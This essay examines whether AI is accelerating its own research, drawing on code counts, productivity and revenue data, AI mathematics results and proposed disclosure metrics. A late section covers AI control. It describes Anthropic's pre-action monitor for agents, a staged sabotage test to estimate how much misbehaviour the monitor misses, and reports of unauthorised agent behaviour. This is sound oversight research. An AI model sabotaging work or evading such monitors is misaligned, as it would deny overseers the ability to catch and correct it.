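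Rising costs don't rule out a self-sustaining loop. Each ECI point takes a roughly constant percentage more computing power than the one before, so the cost per point would rise even if researchers were finding ideas as easily as ever. The loop sustains itself if a better model adds more to research than the next improvement adds to the difficulty. Garicano and Imas provide evidence about the difficulty, but the contribution of better models has been changing faster.

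There is some direct evidence that agents run out of ideas quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. An agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress had largely levelled off by a few thousand dollars of spending. It seems to have found the easy improvements and then struggled with the harder ones. This was one run on one small program, so we can't infer from it where a stronger agent would level off on a frontier model.

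Diminishing returns could also end an acceleration. If chips run a program at 50% of their maximum efficiency, agents can at most double its speed. And if agents improve some parts of training but not others, the parts they can't improve will eventually account for most of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think there will likely be "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the easier gains are gone.

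### The comparison with mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to speed up its own development at an increasing rate. He thinks AI systems will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

His main evidence comes from mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 OpenAI had reported that one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open problems in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research is much like the kind of mathematics that models have mastered, where great persistence and wide knowledge of existing ideas are enough to solve well-defined problems. For example, researchers already knew of attention, the central idea of the Transformer, before the 2017 paper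 that introduced the architecture. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has told him that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier.

Patel thinks this ability is more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of settled conjectures is of limited use to them. An AI company mainly wants a recipe for training a better model, and it can use one without knowing why it works.

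A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that someone must first define a score worth improving, and that this is most of the work. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that good scores already exist. One is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and another could be how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel adds that methods developed for a narrow purpose often work more broadly, as when reasoning models moved from school mathematics and simple coding to many other subjects.

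Wu also doubted that AI could simply automate the production of training data. In reply, Patel cites a study he funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better architectures did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects automated researchers to manage it too.

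I find his comparison stronger for ideas than for experiments. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but finding out whether a new training method works on a large model may require training one. Noahpinion quotes Patel's calculation that an automated researcher working nonstop at ten times a person's speed would do about 50 times as much work each week. By Greenblatt's rule, 50 times the labour with the same chips is equivalent to only about 8.6 times the research input. In Cunningham's calibration, that would eventually make algorithms 8.6 times as efficient and add 14 points to the ECI, about a year's progress at the current rate.

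Patel expects far more than that. He imagines a single year with as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. One large increase in labour wouldn't be enough, so most of that progress would have to come from the loop, with each generation of automated researchers building a considerably better one.

That is possible, because automation would also strengthen the loop. A better model improves only the part of the research that agents do, so it helps less while people do most of the work than it would once agents did all of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could then overcome diminishing returns. So even if the loop's strength is below 1 today, it might not stay there after full automation. Chips for experiments would still be scarce, and I think that is the best reason to doubt Patel's timetable.

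### How near a turning point might be

Most forecasts concern when AI will be able to do the research, not whether progress will then keep accelerating. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He also signed a September 2026 paper with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and others. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that, on some tentative extrapolations in the paper, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Even if it does, the loop could be too weak to sustain itself, for the reasons Good overlooked.

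In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that the difference isn't huge and that society needs a plan in either case.

### Figures that would measure the loop

Developers could estimate the strength of the loop far better than outsiders can. To measure how much a better model adds to research, a company could give some teams the new model and leave others with the old one for a few months, with the same chips for each, and compare what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

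The other half of the estimate is how much effort each further gain takes. Suppose a developer kept its staff and chips constant and gained five ECI points in four months. If the next five points took five months, research would be getting harder faster than AI was getting more helpful; if they took three, the speed-up might be sustaining itself. Developers are unlikely to stop growing to run this test, but one that published its spending on staff, experiments and agents would let others roughly correct for growth. The daily agent spending that Willison read from OpenAI's chart is a start, but it is calculated at customers' prices and can't be compared with the rest of the research budget.

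Counts of code can't replace these figures because they don't measure how much the extra code improved the next model. Code per engineer could rise eightfold with a loop strength of either 0.2 or 1.2. One reader of Kwa's note reported that AI allowed people to test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before. If the same thing happened in an AI company, the amount of merged code would rise sharply while the loop remained weak.

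## Whether the speed-up shows in science and the wider economy

Other companies and laboratories can buy most of the models that AI developers build, so a speed-up at the developers could spread even if it doesn't sustain itself. The effects should appear first in other companies' software, because their engineers use almost the same tools as engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Effects on earnings, national productivity and science should take longer to appear.

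### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for coding agents without limiting their use and had many new projects, so the researchers consider their results closer to an upper bound for the industry than an average.

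The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of about 1.36 (1.5 / 1.1) instead of 1.5.

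The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at April's level of use. But developers chose when to start using AI, and the result depends on the method. Two other methods compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI. They give average gains after adoption of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think both methods understate the effect by attributing much of the company-wide rise in early 2026 to other causes.

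The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how much the additional code was worth, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

The number of lines each developer changed rose an estimated 2.2-fold, whereas merged lines per engineer at Anthropic rose roughly six- to eightfold. The measures and baselines differ, but the gap is large for a company that used Anthropic's coding agent without limits. This may be partly because Anthropic's staff have better models than the company sells. The age of the code probably matters too. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from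 zero.

The gain also created a bottleneck in review. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

Engineers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is some evidence that quality held up. But such checks would miss code that works now but is hard to maintain later. If the company later has to spend months cleaning up that code, the lost time will offset part of the speed-up.

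### From code to software that people use

One company's pull requests are weak evidence of whether customers get more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The earlier date matters because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

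They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding the first kind of agent brought the total effect to 140%, and adding the second brought it to 180%. The effect was much smaller at later stages of production:

| Measure of output | With all three kinds of tool, relative to none |
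|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to people still having to review changes, combine them and decide when a product is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, which makes them poor substitutes. If the two have equal weight and human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and more code than that adds almost nothing.

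An elasticity this low would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's code records. In Kwa's model, an eightfold rise in code with an elasticity of 0.25 would require coding to be about 270 times faster. The two numbers most likely conflict because they measure different things. Researchers can use more code to run more experiments, whereas a finished app needs a limited amount of code and still has to pass through review and release. Extra code may well therefore bring a larger gain in research than in commercial software.

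The number of releases may understate the gain. If commits rise 2.8-fold and releases 1.3-fold, the average release contains more than twice as many commits, and some of those presumably improve the product. To see whether users benefited, the researchers looked at new apps on Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, especially on the App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased on any of the four marketplaces, and a larger share of new apps never reach even a modest audience.

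The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet; the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, which is a large part of the industry and may be where agents help most. Quartz (2026) adds that code can take weeks or months to ship and that autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025, so delay could explain some of the gap between code and releases.

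### Use of AI and company earnings

McKinsey's annual survey asks companies whether AI affects their profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people between May and June. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of smaller companies doing so stayed at 22%.

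Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. But only 37% attributed any of their company's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same as the year before. The share who considered its effect significant and attributed at least 5% of earnings to it also stayed at about 6%.

These answers are rough because few people can work out how much of a company's profit is due to AI, and respondents may be overestimating their own productivity, as METR's programmers did. The 37% figure would also stay the same if every company in that group doubled its gain, although such a doubling is less likely given that the 6% figure stayed flat.

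Earnings are an imperfect guide to productivity. If AI let every accounting firm do the same work with a fifth less labour, and the firms competed on price, their fees would fall and their clients would get most of the benefit. The firms would be more productive without being more profitable, so a survey about earnings would show very little of the improvement.

The U.S. Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they use AI at all. Between December 2025 and May 2026, between 17% and 20% said they did, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said the same. Much of this difference arises because the Census counts a small restaurant and a large bank as one business each, and large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds from the same Census survey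 that firms using AI employ 32% of workers.

Firms' use of AI has risen, but probably less steeply than the published figures have. Until November 2025, the Census asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. The share that did rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in the last months of that question, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group. The Census then began to ask about use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A shop that uses a chatbot only to write job advertisements could now answer yes, so part of the jump from 10% to 17% or more comes from the new wording.

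The Census figure also doesn't show how much a firm uses AI, only whether it does. A firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one where AI agents write most of the software.

### National productivity

The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, with output up 3.7% and hours almost unchanged. This pattern is consistent with AI doing more of the work. But productivity growth swings widely from quarter to quarter, according to Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity*, and the annual rate was only 0.8% in the first quarter.

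Growth over a full year is more informative. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports 2.1% growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is slightly below the average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, so the official data don't yet show productivity growth accelerating, although AI agents spread quickly during those twelve months.

Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, when it averaged 1.5% a year. AI may have contributed recently, but it can't explain much of the early improvement. Haver Analytics dates the start of solid growth to late 2022, more than a year before the Census found 4.6% of firms using AI to produce goods or services. The Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) lists early effects of AI as one possible cause of the recent gains, alongside greater efficiency and workers moving to jobs where they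 produce more.

Even a useful technology might be hard to see in these data. Suppose half of the workers at firms that use AI use it themselves, and it makes them 5% more productive. Since those firms employ 32% of workers, national productivity would rise by 0.8% (0.32 × 0.5 × 5%). Spread over two years, that would add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

Revisions to the productivity data are nearly that large. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. Together with strong growth in the fourth quarter, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. When the bureau revised output, its estimate of productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%.

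The third-quarter figure will probably rise as well. RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reports that the government has raised its estimate of annualised economic growth in that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%. If the figure for hours worked is unchanged, this would add roughly a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth over the year. The increase came from investment as well as consumer spending, and building a data centre counts as output even before anyone does useful work with its chips.

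### Why new technologies reach the statistics late

Computers were also slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow observed that they were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity didn't clearly revive until the late 1990s. Research has found that firms' investments in computers paid off only when they also reorganised their work, trained their staff and let more people make decisions. Electric motors took even longer. Factory owners first used them to replace a central steam engine, and gained much more once they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

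Reorganising work can lower measured productivity at first. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. The firm then assigns 10 of them to redesign its work around AI, while AI makes the other 90 work 5% faster. They produce 94.5 units, so output per employee falls by 5.5%. Statistics from that year would make AI look harmful, even though the firm is building something valuable. If all 100 later return to normal work and are 20% faster, they will produce 120 units.

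Some of the benefit may never appear as output. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their company had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. National accounts generally value software that a firm writes for itself at what it cost to make. If a company spends $5,000 building a tool it would otherwise have bought for $50,000, it saves $45,000, but measured investment in software is lower than if it had bought the tool.

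These explanations make it plausible that AI is doing more good than the statistics show, but they would apply equally to a technology that never produced the expected benefits. The computer is a reassuring example partly because we already know that its benefits eventually appeared.

### What developers' revenue can show

AI developers' revenue has grown much faster than productivity. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), which relies on unnamed sources, implies that OpenAI's revenue has more than tripled from the roughly $20 billion it reached in 2025. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue had passed $65 billion a year by the end of July.

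Growth like this is good evidence of demand. Companies that keep increasing what they spend on a tool usually expect it to be worth the money, and they have information that surveys don't capture. But revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain. Some will be experimenting, and others may be spending because their chief executive has told everyone to use AI.

Anthropic's revenue from a customer can grow many times faster than the customer's output. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, or about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Some of that spending replaced Cursor, another coding tool that the company was giving up.

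The company may still have made a good bargain. In April it spent about $19 on Claude Code per pull request, which is little compared with an engineer's pay. But about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said the cost of running AI was limiting their use of it.

Revenue is also small compared with the economy. The two reported figures total about $135 billion a year, while US output is more than $30 trillion. Even if all the customers were American and gained twice what they paid, their gain would be less than 1% of national output.

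Rising revenue also does not show that a developer's research is speeding up. A developer could stop all research tomorrow and still earn more next year by selling its current model to more people. Revenue helps pay for the chips and staff behind the next model, which is a reason to expect faster progress later, but it is not evidence that AI has already sped up research.

### Mathematics and the enzyme dispute

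Among the sciences, AI's results look most impressive in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with a statement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A month earlier, the company had claimed to have used the same model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the manuscripts include a new result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects.

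Many of the 722 manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so people still have to examine them.

A Lean proof still needs human review. The computer confirms that the conclusion follows from the formal statement, but someone has to check that this statement matches the problem mathematicians care about, and judge which results matter. If an expert spent 40 hours on each of the 722 manuscripts, the work would take one person about 15 years. Mathematicians could face the same problem as the software company's reviewers, who could not keep up with the pull requests.

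Still, this is stronger evidence of faster progress than any count of how much code is written. If the major results hold up, AI has solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. But mathematics also advances when people understand why something is true and find new questions to ask, so these results don't show that the whole field is moving many times faster.

In biology, it is harder to tell even what the AI contributed. On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. A Copenhagen research group then said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

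The dispute is mainly about credit, but it also bears on how much time Claude saved. Claude saved a few weeks if the group was that far from the same conclusion, or years if the group would otherwise have stayed stuck that long. A small saving is more plausible given the four years of earlier work than if Claude had started from nothing, but that work doesn't prove the saving was small, because researchers can be close to an answer for a long time without seeing it.

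Like Anthropic's supervision experiment, a single discovery is poor evidence about a whole field, because outsiders don't know how many other projects produced nothing.

Counting published papers would cover more of science, but it has the same problem as counting lines of code. Writing is one of the things AI does most easily, so the number of papers could rise while the number of discoveries stayed the same. Something similar may already be happening with books. Demirer and colleagues cite a study by Reimers and Waldfogel, which found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined. A useful measure would have to track results that other laboratories reproduce or build on, and those take years to identify.

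### Why medicine can't move at the speed of mathematics

A mathematician can have a computer check a formal proof and then start on the next problem, but a biologist with a promising molecule has to make it, test it in cells and animals, and then find out whether it is safe and works in people. A trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years has to follow them for five years, however capable the AI is.

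Suppose a drug takes 4 years from the first idea to the first human trial and another 8 years to reach patients. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4, so the drug arrives only about 1.4 times as fast. Even a drug designed in a few weeks in 2026 would not reach pharmacies until about 2034, so the absence of AI-designed drugs from pharmacies today is almost no evidence of how good AI is at designing them.

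Besides speeding up drug design, AI could help choose better drugs to test. Most drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many useful drugs, although each one would take as long as before. This is perhaps the most realistic way for medical progress to double without shortening trials. It depends on whether AI can predict what a molecule will do in a human body, which Anthropic's code records and automation index don't measure.

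AI could also supply many more candidate treatments than people do now, but this helps only if hospitals, patients and money are available to test them. Otherwise the candidates would wait for testing, much as pull requests wait for review.

### What carries over from the developers

AI developers get the best models first, work mostly on software, and decide for themselves how much people must check, whereas a bank or hospital has to satisfy a regulator. A customer without these advantages will probably gain less from the same model.

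Anthropic expects bottlenecks to determine the pace of change for most people, and it doesn't claim that its own acceleration will spread at the same rate. The evidence from software fits this. Developers on GitHub made 2.8 times as many commits and 1.3 times as many releases, but people didn't use new apps any more than before. Other industries will have different bottlenecks, but few will have a shorter path from finished work to customers than software distributed through app stores.

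A speed-up at AI developers won't necessarily produce a proportional speed-up elsewhere. A hospital benefits from Anthropic training models faster only if one of those models can do something the hospital needs. Models could improve twice as fast for a year with little effect on the hospital, and then one that could reliably read scans might change a great deal there at once.

The best evidence that the wider gains are only delayed comes from the software company. Its developers produced about 12% more when they first adopted AI, and the estimated gain rose to 51% after three months, 55% after six and 99% after nine. A study that followed them for only a few weeks would have missed most of that gain. Some of the later increase surely came from better models, since several arrived during those months. He and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the new models from those of practice,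 but either cause suggests that early results from other companies will be too low.

Companies also respond to bottlenecks. When human review fell behind, this company brought in AI reviewers within months, without an obvious drop in quality. As models improve, they may take over more of the testing and release work that now limits how much software companies ship. If so, the elasticity that Demirer and colleagues estimated from today's tools would understate what later tools can do.

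The national data show hints of this. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) put trend productivity growth at 2.5%, the strongest since the revival of 1997–2005, and reported early signs of benefit at a few large firms outside the technology industry. It also described adoption as still limited, which leaves plenty of room for AI to contribute more. But the trend includes years when hardly any firms used AI, so it is only weak evidence that AI caused the improvement.

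The argument from delay is convincing for business software, where companies can change how they review and release code within a year or two. It is less convincing for consumer apps, because people have limited time to use them, however quickly developers can make more. In medicine, clinical trials would still have to be run even if every laboratory adopted AI immediately.

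## How the indicators could be improved and independently checked

AI companies hold most of the figures that could show how fast AI research is moving. In January 2026, CSET wrote that evidence on the automation of AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". A developer chooses the measure and the baseline, collects the data, and may have its own models rate the results, as Anthropic did for its automation index. Outsiders can't easily get around this because, as Anthropic correctly notes, public benchmarks don't measure how much AI speeds up AI development.

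### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Developers have some reasons to make their research look fast. Anthropic put the 45-fold rise in code per engineer in a prospectus for investors. It published its automation index five days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and linked the two, writing that "the public needs more information" as the world considers slowing AI development. High figures make that call more persuasive. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, expects that, to attract customers and recruits, developers will publish strong results on tests of AI research ability, and warns that they may leave out weak ones.

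In a risk report, a developer has the opposite incentive, to understate its pace. A fast pace brings it closer to the thresholds in its own safety policy, and Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. The best-documented case is Anthropic's August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

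This doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. It gave METR the private version, and in November it announced that it had met its threshold, though investors may have welcomed that news. But a company can slant its figures in either direction without stating anything false, by choosing which number to put in which document.

A simple remedy would be to set the definitions in advance and use them everywhere. If Anthropic had kept reporting code per engineer as it did in June, readers would know whether the later jump from eightfold to 45-fold came from more code or from a different way of counting it.

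### What GovAI's metrics would add

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics covering how much AI research is done by AI systems, how fast AI progresses and how well people oversee it. They recommend using several together because any one can change for reasons unrelated to automation.

Software could record how researchers spend their time by sorting what is on their screens into activities such as writing code, reading papers and reviewing AI output. Chan and colleagues would consider it strong evidence of automation if researchers moved from doing the work themselves to directing and checking AI.

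Such records would also make counts of code more useful. In Kwa's model, the uplift implied by a 45-fold rise in code depends heavily on how well code substitutes for other work. The model implies that researchers now spend about 4% of their time on coding if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and about 96% if it is 2. Even a crude record could be enough to distinguish these cases, as long as it counted directing an agent as coding.

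The software would miss thinking researchers do away from their desks, and staff may object to a program that monitors their screens. Time use can also change because a company changes its priorities. And a researcher who spends 30 hours a week supervising agents may get a lot done or very little.

Another proposed metric is the share of all research spending that goes to computing power, which should rise as AI takes over work from people. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on researchers and $8 billion on chips for research, a share of 80%. If it spends another $2 billion on running agents, the share rises to 83%. But the share would rise by the same amount if the company spent that money on a larger training run instead, and it would fall from 80% to 75% if chips became a quarter cheaper and nothing else changed.

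To tell these cases apart, Chan and colleagues suggest also tracking how a company divides its computing power among training, experiments, its own agents and its customers. If the company's own use of agents grows faster than its customers' use, automation is a more likely explanation than general growth. The two metrics together would also show what share of the research budget is spent on running AI, which Cunningham and colleagues need to estimate whether the speed-up sustains itself.

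The number of researchers is easier to measure but could mislead, because it may rise even as AI automates more of their work. Chan and colleagues expect automation to eventually reduce the number, though researchers may become more valuable while some of the work still needs them. Anthropic kept hiring rapidly while Claude was taking over most of its coding.

Several of the metrics concern oversight, which matters for speed as well as safety, because fixing errors found months later uses up some of the time that agents saved. A company could randomly sample AI-generated code and analyses, note how carefully a person had checked each one, and record any errors and when they were found. If errors became more common while the checks stayed the same, people would need to supervise the agents more closely. A low error rate would be harder to interpret, since tests designed to catch human errors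 may miss the kinds that AI makes.

All of these metrics could fail to warn of a sudden acceleration. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might automate nearly everything while one task, such as setting research direction, still needed people. Automating that last task might raise the automated share only from 95% to 100%, but it would remove the bottleneck.

### Experiments that come closer to the counterfactual

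Even if auditors confirmed every number, these metrics would mostly describe how a company works with AI. Developers need experiments to estimate how fast they would have moved without AI, or with last year's models.

A developer could give its teams each new model at randomly chosen times and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. Suppose 40 teams take part and half of them get the model three months early. If a typical team's output is 50% above or below the average, the trial could measure the effect only to within about 31 percentage points. It would detect a doubling but couldn't distinguish a gain of 10% from one of 30%. Comparing each team with its own earlier output would reduce this variation. If the typical variation fell to 20%, the margin would be about 12 points.

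The waiting teams would spend three months with a worse model, a serious drawback for a company racing its competitors. Sharing between teams would also distort the comparison. If the early teams used the new model to build a tool and passed it on, the waiting teams would speed up too, and the model would look less useful than it is. The company would have to keep each team's supply of chips constant and have experts judge the results without knowing which model each team had used.

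This trial compares working with a new model to working with the previous one, not to working without AI. But a developer that repeated it with every release could multiply the results to estimate the total gain. If three models in a row raised output by 20%, 30% and 25%, output would reach 1.95 times its original level, as long as each gain carried over to the next model.

Withholding AI from randomly chosen tasks gives a more direct comparison with work done by hand. METR's trials of software developers used this design, but the later one had a problem because people held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. An AI company could avoid this by drawing the tasks from a list that managers had already approved. The trial would take a lot of staff time. If a task takes two days with AI and five without, withholding AI from 100 such tasks adds 300 working days. The comparison would also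 overstate how useful AI is if staff had become less skilled at working without it.

Chan and colleagues propose a version in which people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI all attempt the same research tasks. Suppose people score 50, AI scores 60 and the combination scores 75. People are still adding 15 points to what AI can do alone. If a later model scores 80 alone and 81 with people's help, people add almost nothing on those tasks. These scores depend on how skilled the people are and which tasks the researchers choose, since vague, long projects favour collaboration. Results from different years are also hard to compare if different people take part.

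Repeating the same project with each new model is much cheaper. Anthropic already does this with its task of speeding up training code. A report from the Institute for Progress, a policy research organisation, cites the results as a sign that general gains in coding carry over to AI research (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*). A developer could also repeat a whole research project, such as Anthropic's supervision experiment, which was cheap enough to run again for every model.

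But the agents in that experiment closed nearly the whole performance gap, which leaves later models hardly any room to do better. The solution may also be in a new model's training data, so the project would have to be both difficult and secret. The developer should test old models again whenever it improves the tools around them, or it will credit the new model with gains that came from the tools. And because people choose the project, repeating it doesn't test whether AI can choose a good one.

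A developer could also measure how much less computing power it needs each year to reach the same test score. This measure excludes gains from buying more chips. If the required computing power used to fall threefold a year and now falls fivefold, efficiency is improving about 1.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. To measure this precisely, the company might have to train extra models that it would never sell.

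Results from small models could be misleading. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older architecture in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large. Efficiency can also improve without raising the best achievable score. The measure doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of newly hired researchers or better data, so it would be most useful alongside one of the randomized trials.

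### What developers disclose

Developers have so far promised regular figures more often than experiments. Mint reports that Anthropic plans to keep publishing the three kinds of measurement it released in September 2026, which cover automation, oversight and computing power. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic believes other developers could produce the same automation index and have third parties validate it.

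The oversight figures show why outside validation matters. On Anthropic's main internal platform, an automatic monitor checks every agent action before it happens. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious.

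So few blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot of misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues suggest testing this by instructing an AI to sabotage work in a copy of the company's systems. If the monitor caught 70% of those attempts, the 21,000 blocked actions would imply that about 9,000 more got through. This estimate assumes that every blocked action was real misbehaviour and that real misbehaviour is as easy to detect as the staged kind.

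The figures for computing power depend heavily on definitions. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. Of the part used for research by AI itself, about 12% went to safety work. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports that Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. If such work made up another 10% of the total, counting it as safety work would have raised the reported share from 6% to 16%.

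Journalists can also leave out an indicator's definition. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the 6% to 12% as going to safety monitoring, which is only one kind of safety work.

In the same week, OpenAI announced that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI systems, and released the first six. The reports should help outsiders judge how well the company controls its agents, but they don't measure how much agents speed up its research.

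The law requires less than the companies have volunteered. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A developer could apparently comply without giving any figure for the pace of its research. Chan and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of the computing power used in training, which many developers stopped publishing in 2024. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about the automation of their research. They also want Congress to protect whistleblowers and require companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks.

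### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators now work under much better terms than when they first tested frontier models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right or responsibility to share its findings outside the companies.

For METR's November 2026 assessment, Anthropic could still redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. The terms for evaluators who work inside the company restrict Anthropic more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work with access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people have company hardware, office space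 and internal tools, and can publish without prior approval.

Anthropic can ask this team to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. McCandlish has said the November study was separate from this arrangement. These terms would probably have let METR publish more of its November evidence, since research headcount and spending on agents don't obviously belong to any of those categories.

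METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI had promised to bring in evaluators similarly, but in mid-October only Anthropic's were in place.

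Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the parallel isn't perfect. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, METR is there by agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially, and METR doesn't take payment from it. But an evaluator that relies on a company for access may still hesitate to antagonise it.

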